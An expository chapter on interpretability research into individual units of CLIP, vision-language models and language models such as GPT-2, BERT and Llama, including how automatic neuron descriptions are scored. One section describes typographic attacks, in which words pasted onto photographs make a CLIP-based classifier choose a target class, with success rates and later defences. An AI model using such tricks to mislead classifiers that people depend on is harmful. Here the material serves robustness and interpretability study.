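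## What do the multimodal neurons in CLIP respond to?

Units near the end of a network may respond to a film character, a country or a mood, which are much harder to vary in small steps than curves. The best-known units of this kind are in CLIP, a model OpenAI released in January 2021.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks whose outputs are lists of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with captions from the internet. If u is the output for an image and v the output for a caption, their similarity is

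s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Training raises s for an image and its own caption and lowers s for that image and the captions of other images. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the photograph. A film still, a comic strip and a T-shirt with a name printed on it may all have captions that mention Spider-Man, so training favours an image encoder that gives them similar outputs.

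### The Spider-Man unit

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image encoders of four CLIP models, mainly a mid-sized convolutional network called RN50x4. They focused on its last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 units. For each unit, they looked at synthetic images and at the dataset images that activated it most. They also turned English words into pictures and noted which ones activated the unit most. These tests didn't use the text encoder, so a unit that "responds to a word" here responds to a picture of that word.

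Unit 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume and of spiders, to comic-book drawings and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". A photograph of a spider and the printed word have almost no shapes or colours in common, so the unit can't be responding to a shared visual pattern. By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve units, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

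Goh and colleagues sorted the units they found by hand into families, including units for people, emotions, religions, brands, holidays, fictional universes, art styles and time periods. One unit for yellow responds to the colour and also to the written words "banana" and "lemon". Others seem to respond to the number of copies of an object in the picture. A few respond to spelling rather than meaning, such as one for words that end in "-ing".

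Region units respond to place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 units in RN50x4, the five strongest words were all geographic. The team estimates that about 4 per cent of the units are regional, or up to 8 per cent on a looser definition. Some units combine subjects in ways that reflect prejudice. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, lists a Middle East unit associated with terrorism and an immigration unit that responds to Latin America.

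One of CLIP's three units for parts of Africa responds to different things at medium and high activations. The team labelled more than 400 images from across the unit's range of activations. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations, but the much more common medium ones came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. A label based only on the images with the highest activations would have left out this response to people.

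### Faceted feature visualization

Units that respond to photographs, drawings and words are difficult to show in one synthetic image. Ordinary feature visualization tends to mix the different versions into a meaningless picture or show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text, logos or indoor scenes:

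1. Collect images of the theme, and train a simple linear classifier to distinguish them from ordinary images by the activations in an earlier layer. The classifier gives each earlier unit a weight, and w is the list of weights.
2. Write g(x) for the earlier layer's activations on image x, and f(g(x)) for the activation of the unit under study.
3. Adjust the image to maximise f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

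The gradient ∇f gives the effect of each earlier unit on the unit under study. Multiplying it by g(x) estimates each earlier unit's contribution, and the second term rewards contributions from earlier units typical of the theme.

Suppose the theme is text and two earlier units respond to letters, each with a weight of 1 and an activation of 1. The first responds to "SPI" and has an effect of 0.5 on the Spider-Man unit, while the second responds to "QU" and has no effect on it. The simpler term, wᵀg(x), would reward both equally and might fill the image with irrelevant letters. The team's term gives 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, and they report that it produced far better images.

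For emotion units, the face theme produced smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces. These images suggest what a unit's preferred face looks like, but they are weak evidence that the unit responds to faces at all, because the objective rewards face-like images. Stronger evidence has to come from the photographs and printed words.

### The Trump unit across its whole range

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model. To study the Trump unit in RN50x4, Nick Cammarata labelled about 650 images from across its range of activations, using the same blind method as for the curve unit. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures and political symbols.

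Goh and colleagues then searched the internet for photographs of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone. Photographs of Trump activated the unit most, and those of close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly. Everyone was in the same setting, so microphones and podiums can't explain the differences. The researchers describe the unit as a landscape of associations with Trump as the tallest peak.

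The 90 per cent figure applies only to very strong activations, which are rare, and it doesn't show how many images of Trump the unit misses. The photographs from the internet search give some evidence of this, but only for clear pictures of faces.

The unit's weighted sum was 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero for many images related to black and gay rights. The team confirmed this with twenty more images from a web search. The effect on CLIP's output is unclear because the activation function turns negative sums into zero, so later layers receive the same value from this unit for a rainbow flag as for any other image with a negative sum.

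### Emotion words as combinations of units

English has many more words for emotions than this layer has emotion units. Goh and colleagues investigated how CLIP matches images to the emotion words that have no unit of their own. Ignoring image position and scaling, the similarity between an image and a sentence is roughly xᵀWt, where x is the list of unit activations, t is the text encoder's output for the sentence, and W is a fixed table of weights. For a given sentence, Wt assigns each image unit a weight.

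The team calculated these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", and then used a sparse regression to find the few units that best distinguished each emotion word from the others. In terms of the team's own names for the units, some of the results were:

- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- surprised = celebration + shock

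To check these sums, the researchers raised the activation of each sum's top unit while CLIP processed a blank image, and the image's similarity to the emotion word increased. This supports the first term of each sum more than the rest. The researchers also manually removed some units that responded to short fragments of text, so the published sums are simpler than the model's actual weights. Other sums also reflect stereotypes. For example, a unit for Asian culture contributes to "pressured".

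Similarly, the vast majority of people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. CLIP represents each of them with a combination of units, often units for related subjects. Some things are harder to trace to particular units. OpenAI found that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, but could find neither a San Francisco unit nor a simple combination of units such as "California" and "city".

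### When a written word overrides the object

If a unit responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else might fool the model. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was using text to classify images and suggested testing this. In the main experiment, the team added the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder then chose the target class. Without added text, the classifier was right 74.2 per cent of the time.

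| Added text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. The most successful attack worked 97 per cent of the time. However, the team chose texts that seemed likely to work, by looking at what activated particular units or by searching the class names, so success rates for arbitrary words are probably lower.

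The "$$$" attack is more informative about single units than the "shark" attack, even though it succeeded less often. The string "$$$" doesn't name a piggy bank, but a finance unit responds to both, and the team used this to predict an error that few people would have guessed. However, adding text changes many units' activations at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from that unit.

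Misleading text in an image still lowers the accuracy of vision-language models, by an average of 26 per cent across the 99 models tested on the SCAM benchmark, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026). The same paper attributes the effect in CLIP's transformer versions to particular attention heads in the later layers, which carry information about the text to the output. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reduced the effect using a different component, a set of units in CLIP that produce unusually large values at a few places in the image. Moving those values to the location of the text effectively masked the word. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers had shown by 2022 that CLIP's processing of written words can be separated from its processing of objects. Multimodal units are therefore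 at most part of the explanation, at least in transformers.

### Are these units like the Jennifer Aniston cell?

Goh and colleagues present their units as counterparts of the human cells that Quian Quiroga's team recorded. The units and cells are most alike in their invariance. The Spider-Man unit, like the Halle Berry cell, responds to its subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Some units and cells also respond to similar subjects. The CLIP team found no Jennifer Aniston unit, but they found one for *Friends* that responds to her.

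Neither the MTL cells nor the CLIP units fit the description of a grandmother cell, because both respond to related people. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) suggests that a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston may represent something she merely brings to mind, which would explain why it later responded to her co-star. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) points out that one could keep the grandmother cell idea by widening the concept, so that a cell that responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda would be a "Famous Jedi" cell. One could do the same for CLIP units, but if any set of responses can count as one concept, the claim that a unit represents a single concept cannot be tested.

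CLIP's units seem to respond more broadly than the human cells. The Trump unit's activation varies gradually across a wide range of people and symbols, while the two-population model holds that most cells in the same part of the brain are almost silent. The comparison is uneven because the patients saw about a hundred subjects and CLIP's units were tested on millions of images.

The number of units per subject is also easier to establish in CLIP than in the brain. The 2018 paper infers that the brain must have many Jennifer Aniston cells, because if there were only one, the chance of finding it would be negligible. In CLIP, researchers can examine every unit in the layer, and they find that most people have no unit of their own.

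*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) reports that models like CLIP match activity in the hippocampus better than purely visual models do. But brain scans can't distinguish single cells, so the study compared whole patterns of activity and provides no direct evidence that CLIP's units resemble individual hippocampal cells.

Goh and colleagues are wary of the term "concept neuron" because they think it encourages people to read too much into the units. They prefer to compare the units to the topics that language models learn, where a unit's activation reflects how closely an input relates to a subject. This comparison fits the Trump unit much better than calling it a detector for one man.

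### How many of the units are polysemantic?

The team checked a sample of 50 units from the layer and classed 76 per cent as interpretable, 18 per cent as polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6 per cent as not yet interpretable. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 64 to 88 per cent for the interpretable share and roughly 7 to 29 per cent for the polysemantic share.

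These figures also depend on how broadly one defines a subject. The team counted a unit as interpretable if it responded to Barack Obama and, more weakly, to Michelle Obama. A stricter judge might count fewer units as having one subject.

Some polysemantic units respond to an odd mix of subjects whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. These units respond to the written words and also to other things connected with each word. Goh and colleagues called them "conjoined" and did not rule out that the overlap is a coincidence.

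### What CLIP's units contribute to the output

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied what units add to the output in a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. The encoder divides the image into patches, and a separate "class token" collects information from them and provides the output. The MLP units' direct contribution to the output is almost constant, so the researchers followed each unit's contribution through the attention heads in later layers.

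At patch i, a unit with activation pᵢ adds pᵢ times its output vector v to the residual stream. A later head gives the patch an attention weight aᵢ and multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix M, and a final matrix P converts the result to the output space. Leaving aside rescaling, the unit's contribution through that head is

(Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ) · PMv.

The sum in brackets depends on the image, but PMv doesn't. Adding these terms over all later heads gives the unit's second-order effect.

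For each unit, this effect was significant on fewer than 2 per cent of images, and a single direction in the output space approximated it well. The text encoder's outputs lie in the same space, so the team could describe each direction as a weighted sum of words. The words for one unit included "snowy" and "frost". Another unit's words included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images showed both cars and boats.

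Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each unit corresponds to several, often unrelated concepts. The word lists alone are weak evidence for this, because the method returns as many words as the researcher requests, up to 128 in their tests, and some of the concepts are related, such as cars and boats, which are both vehicles. In a stronger test, the team used the mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. They found words that shared units with the wrong class, then used a language model and an image generator to make pictures from them. On average, 22.7 of 100 such pictures of dogs led CLIP to choose "deer" over "dog", compared with 0.3 for random units. In four other tasks, the method succeeded between 5 and 8 times in 100. The mixing therefore affects CLIP's behaviour, but usually only a little.

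This seems to conflict with the 18 per cent that Goh and colleagues reported, but the two studies examined different layers of different networks. One study also looked mainly at what activates a unit, and the other at what the unit adds to the output.

Removing units one at a time would have revealed little, because many units in CLIP represent the same thing. Replacing a whole layer's activations with their averages still left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3 per cent. Replacing only the second-order effects, so that later layers could not compensate, reduced it to 29.6 per cent.

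### Do such units need captions?

CLIP's abstract units may come from its training on captions. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found units for broad categories such as music in CLIP, but not in transformers trained only to classify images. However, these models were also trained on different images, so captions may not be the only cause.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that difference by training CLIP and DINO, which learns from images without captions or labels, on the same 10 million images with the same network design. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 65.8 and 66.4 per cent. CLIP tended to treat images as similar if they showed the same kind of object or contained the same text, while DINO relied more on colour and style. When the team connected each encoder to a language model, the CLIP version scored 47.5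 per cent on questions about text in images and the DINO version scored 40.0. Captions help a model link images to written words, at least at this scale.

Captions are not strictly necessary for a vision model to learn what printed words mean. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested the latest DINO models, DINOv3, with words printed on 96 background images. For each word, they took the model's output for each image, subtracted its output for the same background with a scrambled patch in place of the letters, and averaged the differences. In the two largest models, 60 per cent of country names had their capital among the ten most similar words out of 1,560. The figure was 55 per cent for a CLIP model and close to zero for the earlier DINOv2. In one of these DINOv3 models, more than half of 200 printed object names were closer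 to photographs of the object they named than to photographs of any of 999 other classes.

This result is surprising, but training on images alone still exposed DINOv3 to language, because its images came mostly from public Instagram posts, which often contain text. Gjølbye and colleagues can't tell whether the model learned the connections from words next to objects or from words next to other words. Earlier image-only models with a billion or more parameters didn't show this effect, so size alone doesn't explain it.

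Gjølbye and colleagues compared whole outputs rather than single units. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of units in separately trained models that were each other's closest match across 50,000 generated images. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by more than half.

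The team then showed GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for samples of units and asked whether each unit responded to one coherent visual feature. In CLIP-type models, the share of units judged coherent rose with model size among matched units and fell among the rest. The trend was similar in DINOv2, an image-only model, which suggests that coherent units don't depend on captions. But top images can make a unit look more coherent than it is. The test also didn't include written words, so it remains open whether any single unit in an image-only model responds to both an object and its name.

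### Units in later vision-language models

Many later systems feed the output of an image encoder into a language model, so the same MLP units process both images and text. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Xu, Lan and colleagues examined all 352,256 MLP units in the language model of LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023. For each unit, they took the 50 images that activated it most, out of 23,000 images with descriptions, and checked whether the unit responded strongly to the image, the text or both.

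By their criterion, 5.5 per cent of units were clearly multimodal, 5.4 per cent visual and 14.2 per cent textual, while another 5.7 per cent responded strongly to neither pictures nor text. The remaining units, about 69 per cent, didn't fit clearly into any group. The multimodal units were most common in the later layers. One responded both to a picture of doughnuts and to the word for them. A unit could count as multimodal if it responded to both parts of an example, even if their subjects differed, although the team reports that the subjects usually matched.

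The automatic descriptions of the multimodal units were poor. When a program used a description to predict a unit's activations, the predicted and real activations had an average correlation of only 0.235. The doughnut unit may therefore be much easier to describe than a typical multimodal unit.

Multimodal neurons don't require joint training on images and text. According to *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues found them in 2023 in a language model trained only on text, after connecting it to an image encoder without changing the language model's weights. Disabling these neurons changed the model's captions.

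Even so, a model may use mostly different units for the same subject in pictures and in words. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) identified the units that contributed most to answers in Qwen-VL, another open model, first when the prompt was only an image and then when it was only text. The overlap between the two sets was about 0.3.

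## What do single neurons in language models respond to?

Text cannot be varied smoothly the way an image can. Hubel and Wiesel could rotate a slit of light by a few degrees and watch a cell's response fade, but no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", and replacing one with the other changes the spelling, the meaning and the likely next word all at once. It is also harder to synthesise a neuron's preferred input, because text consists of tokens from a fixed list (50,257 of them in GPT-2), and a small step along the gradient from a token's embedding usually gives a vector that matches no token.

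A neuron in a language model also responds many times to one passage, because the model computes its activation at every token. In GPT-style models, each activation depends on the current token and the text before it. A preferred input is therefore a passage together with the token at which the neuron responded most. If that token is "return" in a line of code, the cause may be the word or the code around it. To separate the two, a researcher can build about the closest equivalent of a tuning curve that text allows, by looking at the neuron's responses to the same word in other contexts and to other words in the same code.

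### The sentiment neuron

The first famous neuron of this kind came from a recurrent network built before transformers became dominant. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained the network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It processed one character at a time and carried a list of 4,096 numbers forward from each character to the next.

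The team then used these 4,096 numbers as inputs to simple classifiers that judged whether a review was positive or negative. One type of classifier, trained with a penalty for every weight it used, put most of its weight on a single unit. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.3 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The network had been trained without labels showing which reviews were positive. It presumably learned to track sentiment because a reviewer's opinion helps to predict the words that follow.

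The result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the film reviews were split evenly between positive and negative, and the set left out middling ratings. The comparison also doesn't show that sentiment is stored only in this unit, since the other 4,095 units might have done nearly as well without it. Nor does accuracy on reviews show how the unit responds to other kinds of text, such as recipes or legal contracts.

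### Sparse probing

Radford's team found their neuron because a classifier happened to settle on it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, made a systematic method of this. They choose a property, such as "this text is in French", and label many passages as having it or lacking it. Then they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations in one layer. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons:

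probability of French = σ(b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ),

where a₁ to aₖ are the chosen neurons' activations, the other letters are numbers set in training, and σ squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. With k = 1, the probe is just one neuron with a threshold. Larger values of k make the choice of neurons hard, since a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion different sets of three. The team therefore kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two groups of passages, and then either dropped the least useful ones step by step or, for small k, ran a slower algorithm that provably finds the best set among those left.

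Gurnee and colleagues did this for more than 100 properties in seven models from the open Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The clearest single neurons respond to the kind of text the model is reading. One is active on tokens in French passages and rarely elsewhere, another on documents from the US patent office, and a third on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responds to it only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons help the model distinguish different uses of the same token. Consistent with this, switching one off harms the model's predictions mainly in the matching context.

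They call these context neurons and found most of them in the middle layers. GPT-2 small has at least one in its first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found it with a different method, using the model's weights, and describes it as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. Some attention heads spread their attention so broadly and evenly that a weighted sum of the surrounding tokens approximates their output. The model's weights can then be used to work out which surrounding tokens would activate a neuron.

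Researchers need to check a probe's score before using it to label a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues had trained the French probe on activations averaged over whole passages, which can't show whether a neuron responds to French in general or only to French nouns, so they also recorded the response to every token. They found other neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged the activations for each token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, and the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.

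Their most instructive case is a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were so rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples that they barely affected the score. The test could likewise miss a second trigger for the French neuron if it occurred once in a million tokens, and the team doesn't claim to have ruled this out. They report that the French neuron responds to French names in other languages, and that many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments.

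### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In each case, the choice of text affected what a neuron seemed to respond to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues, shows how badly this can mislead researchers. BERT is a language model Google released in 2018. The team ran sentences from four datasets through it: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books. For a given neuron, they read the sentences in each dataset that activated it most and looked for a pattern.

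They often found a convincing pattern, but the same neuron could have a different convincing pattern in each dataset. Someone who used only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the pattern they found. Directions that combined many neurons produced the same illusion.

The team traced it to two main causes. First, BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Second, each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, in its own part of the space. Suppose a neuron's activation rises steadily from left to right across a map of sentences. In a dataset of questions, the rightmost group might be questions about exam dates, while in a collection of novels it might be descriptions of storms. Each group would suggest a different label for the neuron, but neither would describe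 what it computes.

The neurons in this study were coordinates of BERT's output rather than hidden units of an MLP layer, which probably made the illusion worse. An MLP layer applies its activation function to each hidden unit separately, which makes it somewhat more likely that single units line up with what the network represents. The residual stream has no such step. But MLP neurons can mislead in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues examined one in the smallest Pythia model that responds to many unrelated phrases, among them "prime factors". They first used 300 million tokens of text. When they ran 10 billion tokens from the same collection's training set, 16 of the 20 strongest examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron responds to a fragment of German.

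Researchers can check a neuron's description against several dissimilar datasets and trust it only if it holds in all of them. It also helps to compare the neuron with random directions in activation space, because if their top sentences look just as coherent, coherence is not evidence about the neuron. A more demanding test is to look for strong activations in text that should not activate the neuron if the description is right. For the French neuron, this means reading the strongest examples from datasets that contain hardly any French.

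### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If a neuron's apparent meaning were only an accident of training or of the dataset, another model would probably not contain the same neuron. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and other colleagues tested whether the same neurons appear in different models. They compared versions of GPT-2 with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For every pair of neurons in two models, they calculated the correlation between their activations over 100 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if it correlated much more strongly with its best matches in the other models than with random mixtures of those models' neurons.

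Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons passed the test, and these were easier to describe than most. Some responded to one particular token, words starting with a certain letter, or a token's position in the passage, and others responded to grammar or subject matter. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something useful for the models to learn.

The low percentage is harder to interpret. The conditions were as favourable as possible, so models with different designs or data would probably share fewer neurons. But two models could represent the same property across different combinations of neurons, in which case no single pair would match.

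### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some of the universal neurons had unusually large output vectors but little direct influence on which token the model predicted. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Alessandro Stolfo, Ben Wu and colleagues worked out what these neurons do. Before a transformer computes scores for possible next tokens from the residual stream, it rescales the stream to a standard size. The neurons add to parts of the stream that barely affect the scores. This increases the stream's overall magnitude, so the rescaling shrinks everything else.

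For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0) and the scores depend only on the first two numbers. Dividing by the length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a neuron adds 12 to the third number, the length becomes 13 and the result is about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two numbers keep their proportions but are less than half as large, so all the scores shrink with them. Smaller scores make the prediction less confident but leave the order of the tokens the same. Three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, and halving the scores changes these to about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

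Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. They found them in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also described token frequency neurons, which shift the model's predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency. In one case study, entropy neurons became active when a passage started to repeat itself, a situation in which a model can easily assign too high a probability to the repetition continuing.

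An entropy neuron's role is clear only from its output vector. A researcher who read only the passages that activate it might notice the repetition, or might see nothing in common. Output vectors can also refine a roughly correct description. Gurnee et al. (2023) found neurons that respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence, then calculated which next tokens each one makes more likely. Most capitalised words became more likely and most lower-case words less likely. The lower-case exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help with the full stops in web addresses.

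### Language-specific neurons

The French neuron came from models trained mostly on English. In models built for many languages, Tianyi Tang and colleagues (2024) searched for such neurons with a measure based on entropy. For each language j, let pⱼ be the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They divide each pⱼ by the sum over all languages, so that the results qⱼ add up to 1, and calculate

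H = −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ.

A neuron that is active on 40 per cent of French tokens and 1 per cent of tokens in each of three other languages has an H of about 0.33. If it were equally active in all four, H would be 1.39, the highest possible value. H does not depend on how often the neuron is active overall. A neuron active on 0.4 per cent of French tokens and 0.01 per cent of tokens in each of the other languages also has an H of about 0.33, so the team separately required that a neuron be fairly active in at least one language.

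Tang and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2024) instead ranked neurons by how well their activations separated one language from five others, and found that the neurons for different languages overlapped by less than 5 per cent. Both teams found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers, and both changed a model's behaviour in a language by changing the activations of that language's neurons.

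This seems to conflict with the finding that context neurons sit mostly in the middle layers. The models differ, but so do the criteria for a language neuron. A neuron that responds only to the token for "être" is highly specific to French by either team's measure. One would expect such neurons near the input, where the model is still identifying tokens, and near the output, where it is producing French words. Gurnee's French neuron meets a stricter requirement because it is active on most tokens in a French passage. Tang's team chose the 1 per cent figure in advance, so it isn't an estimate of how many neurons are devoted to languages.

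### Automatic descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Like Network Dissection, a probe can only find what somebody has already labelled. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, started from the neurons instead and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the procedure has four steps:

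1. Run tens of thousands of short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keep those with the highest activations. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), there were 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, and GPT-4 saw the top five.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens of these excerpts with the neuron's activation on each, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description. If the neuron is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains, the prompt adjusts for this by picking out the tokens with activations above zero.
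3. Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, but not the activations, and have it predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token. This is the simulation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the simulated and the real activations. This is the description's score.

Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "Friday", and one of the new excerpts is "Meet Friday , not Monday". The real activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. A perfect simulator given the description "the word Friday" would predict exactly these numbers, for a score of 1. Given "days of the week", it would predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, for a score of about 0.61.

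A description scores well if it lets GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations, so in principle a description that no person would understand could score well. To check this, the team asked people to compare descriptions, and they tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The team also replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model ran and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This is a better test but takes more compute, and the correlation gave similar enough results that the team used it almost everywhere.

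Most of GPT-4's neuron descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to zero. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the model being studied got larger. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. The 1,000 best-described neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI's announcement of the work called most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting". The more interesting ones included neurons for similes and one that responds when something breaks a pattern.

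### What the figure of 1.7 per cent measures

People have since quoted this study as showing that only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, for example, reports that in 2023 Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of them, and contrasts this with about 70 per cent of a sample in 2026. The figure depends on a cut-off, and on which excerpts the team used for scoring. These are the counts when half the excerpts were random and half came from the neuron's strongest activations:

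| Score above | Neurons | Share of 307,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5,203 | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | about 1,700 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 189 | 0.06% |

The cut-off behind the 1.7 per cent is therefore 0.7, a correlation at which the simulation accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations (0.7² = 0.49). This agrees with a separate result from Bills and colleagues, who also searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that these combinations scored 0.718 on average, higher than roughly 98.5 per cent of single neurons.

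The 1.7 per cent is easily confused with the count of about 1,700 in the middle row. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) gives that count for scores of at least 0.8, while OpenAI announced only that there were more than 1,000.

When the team scored descriptions on random excerpts alone, only 732 neurons (0.2 per cent) scored above 0.7. Neurons are inactive on most random text, and their few activations there are mostly weak, so a description based on the five strongest excerpts may not cover them. Neither percentage measures how many neurons a person could understand, because a neuron also falls below the threshold if GPT-4 writes a poor description or misreads a good one, or if no short phrase can express what the neuron does. Since the percentages reflect what this procedure achieved in 2023, they are a poor baseline for later studies that ask people or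 newer models whether a neuron has one main meaning.

### What a high score can hide

High scores can also be misleading. If the excerpt in the example had been "Meet Friday , not later", the description "days of the week" would have scored a perfect 1, because there would have been no other day to get wrong. The few random excerpts may not mention any day either, so the score, like precision among top images, barely penalises a description that is too broad. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, makes this criticism in its work on automatic descriptions, calling the method biased towards recall.

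In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a strict claim that the neuron activates on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Even these descriptions had a precision of only 0.64, so more than a third of the activations they predicted did not occur. The researchers also found little or no sign that the neurons had the causal role that their descriptions implied.

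The descriptions may be meant only as hints for a reader. "Words related to time", for example, doesn't settle whether "soon" should count. So a high score doesn't guarantee that a description is precise enough to be false. Atkinson and Feucht observe that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague.

### Better descriptions since 2023

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, improved nearly every step of the method and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 458,752 MLP neurons. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, and a description of only the top excerpts would miss the negative side, so they described each side separately. For example, one neuron's most negative activations were on passages about places such as Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive ones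 were on passages with words such as "Eastern" and "east coast".

They marked the strongly activating tokens within the text instead of printing a number after every token. This made the excerpts easier for the describing model to read. Then they generated 25 candidate descriptions for each side of each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. Candidates for the same neuron could differ greatly. For one neuron in the last layer, with top excerpts in English, Russian and Italian, one candidate was about technical information or official documents and scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ", and scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to the letters "ab" in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

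To make so many simulations affordable, the team trained a small model solely to predict activations from descriptions. The project cost roughly $21,000, or about $0.046 per neuron. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, while those of a human expert who spent about three and a half minutes on each neuron scored 0.55.

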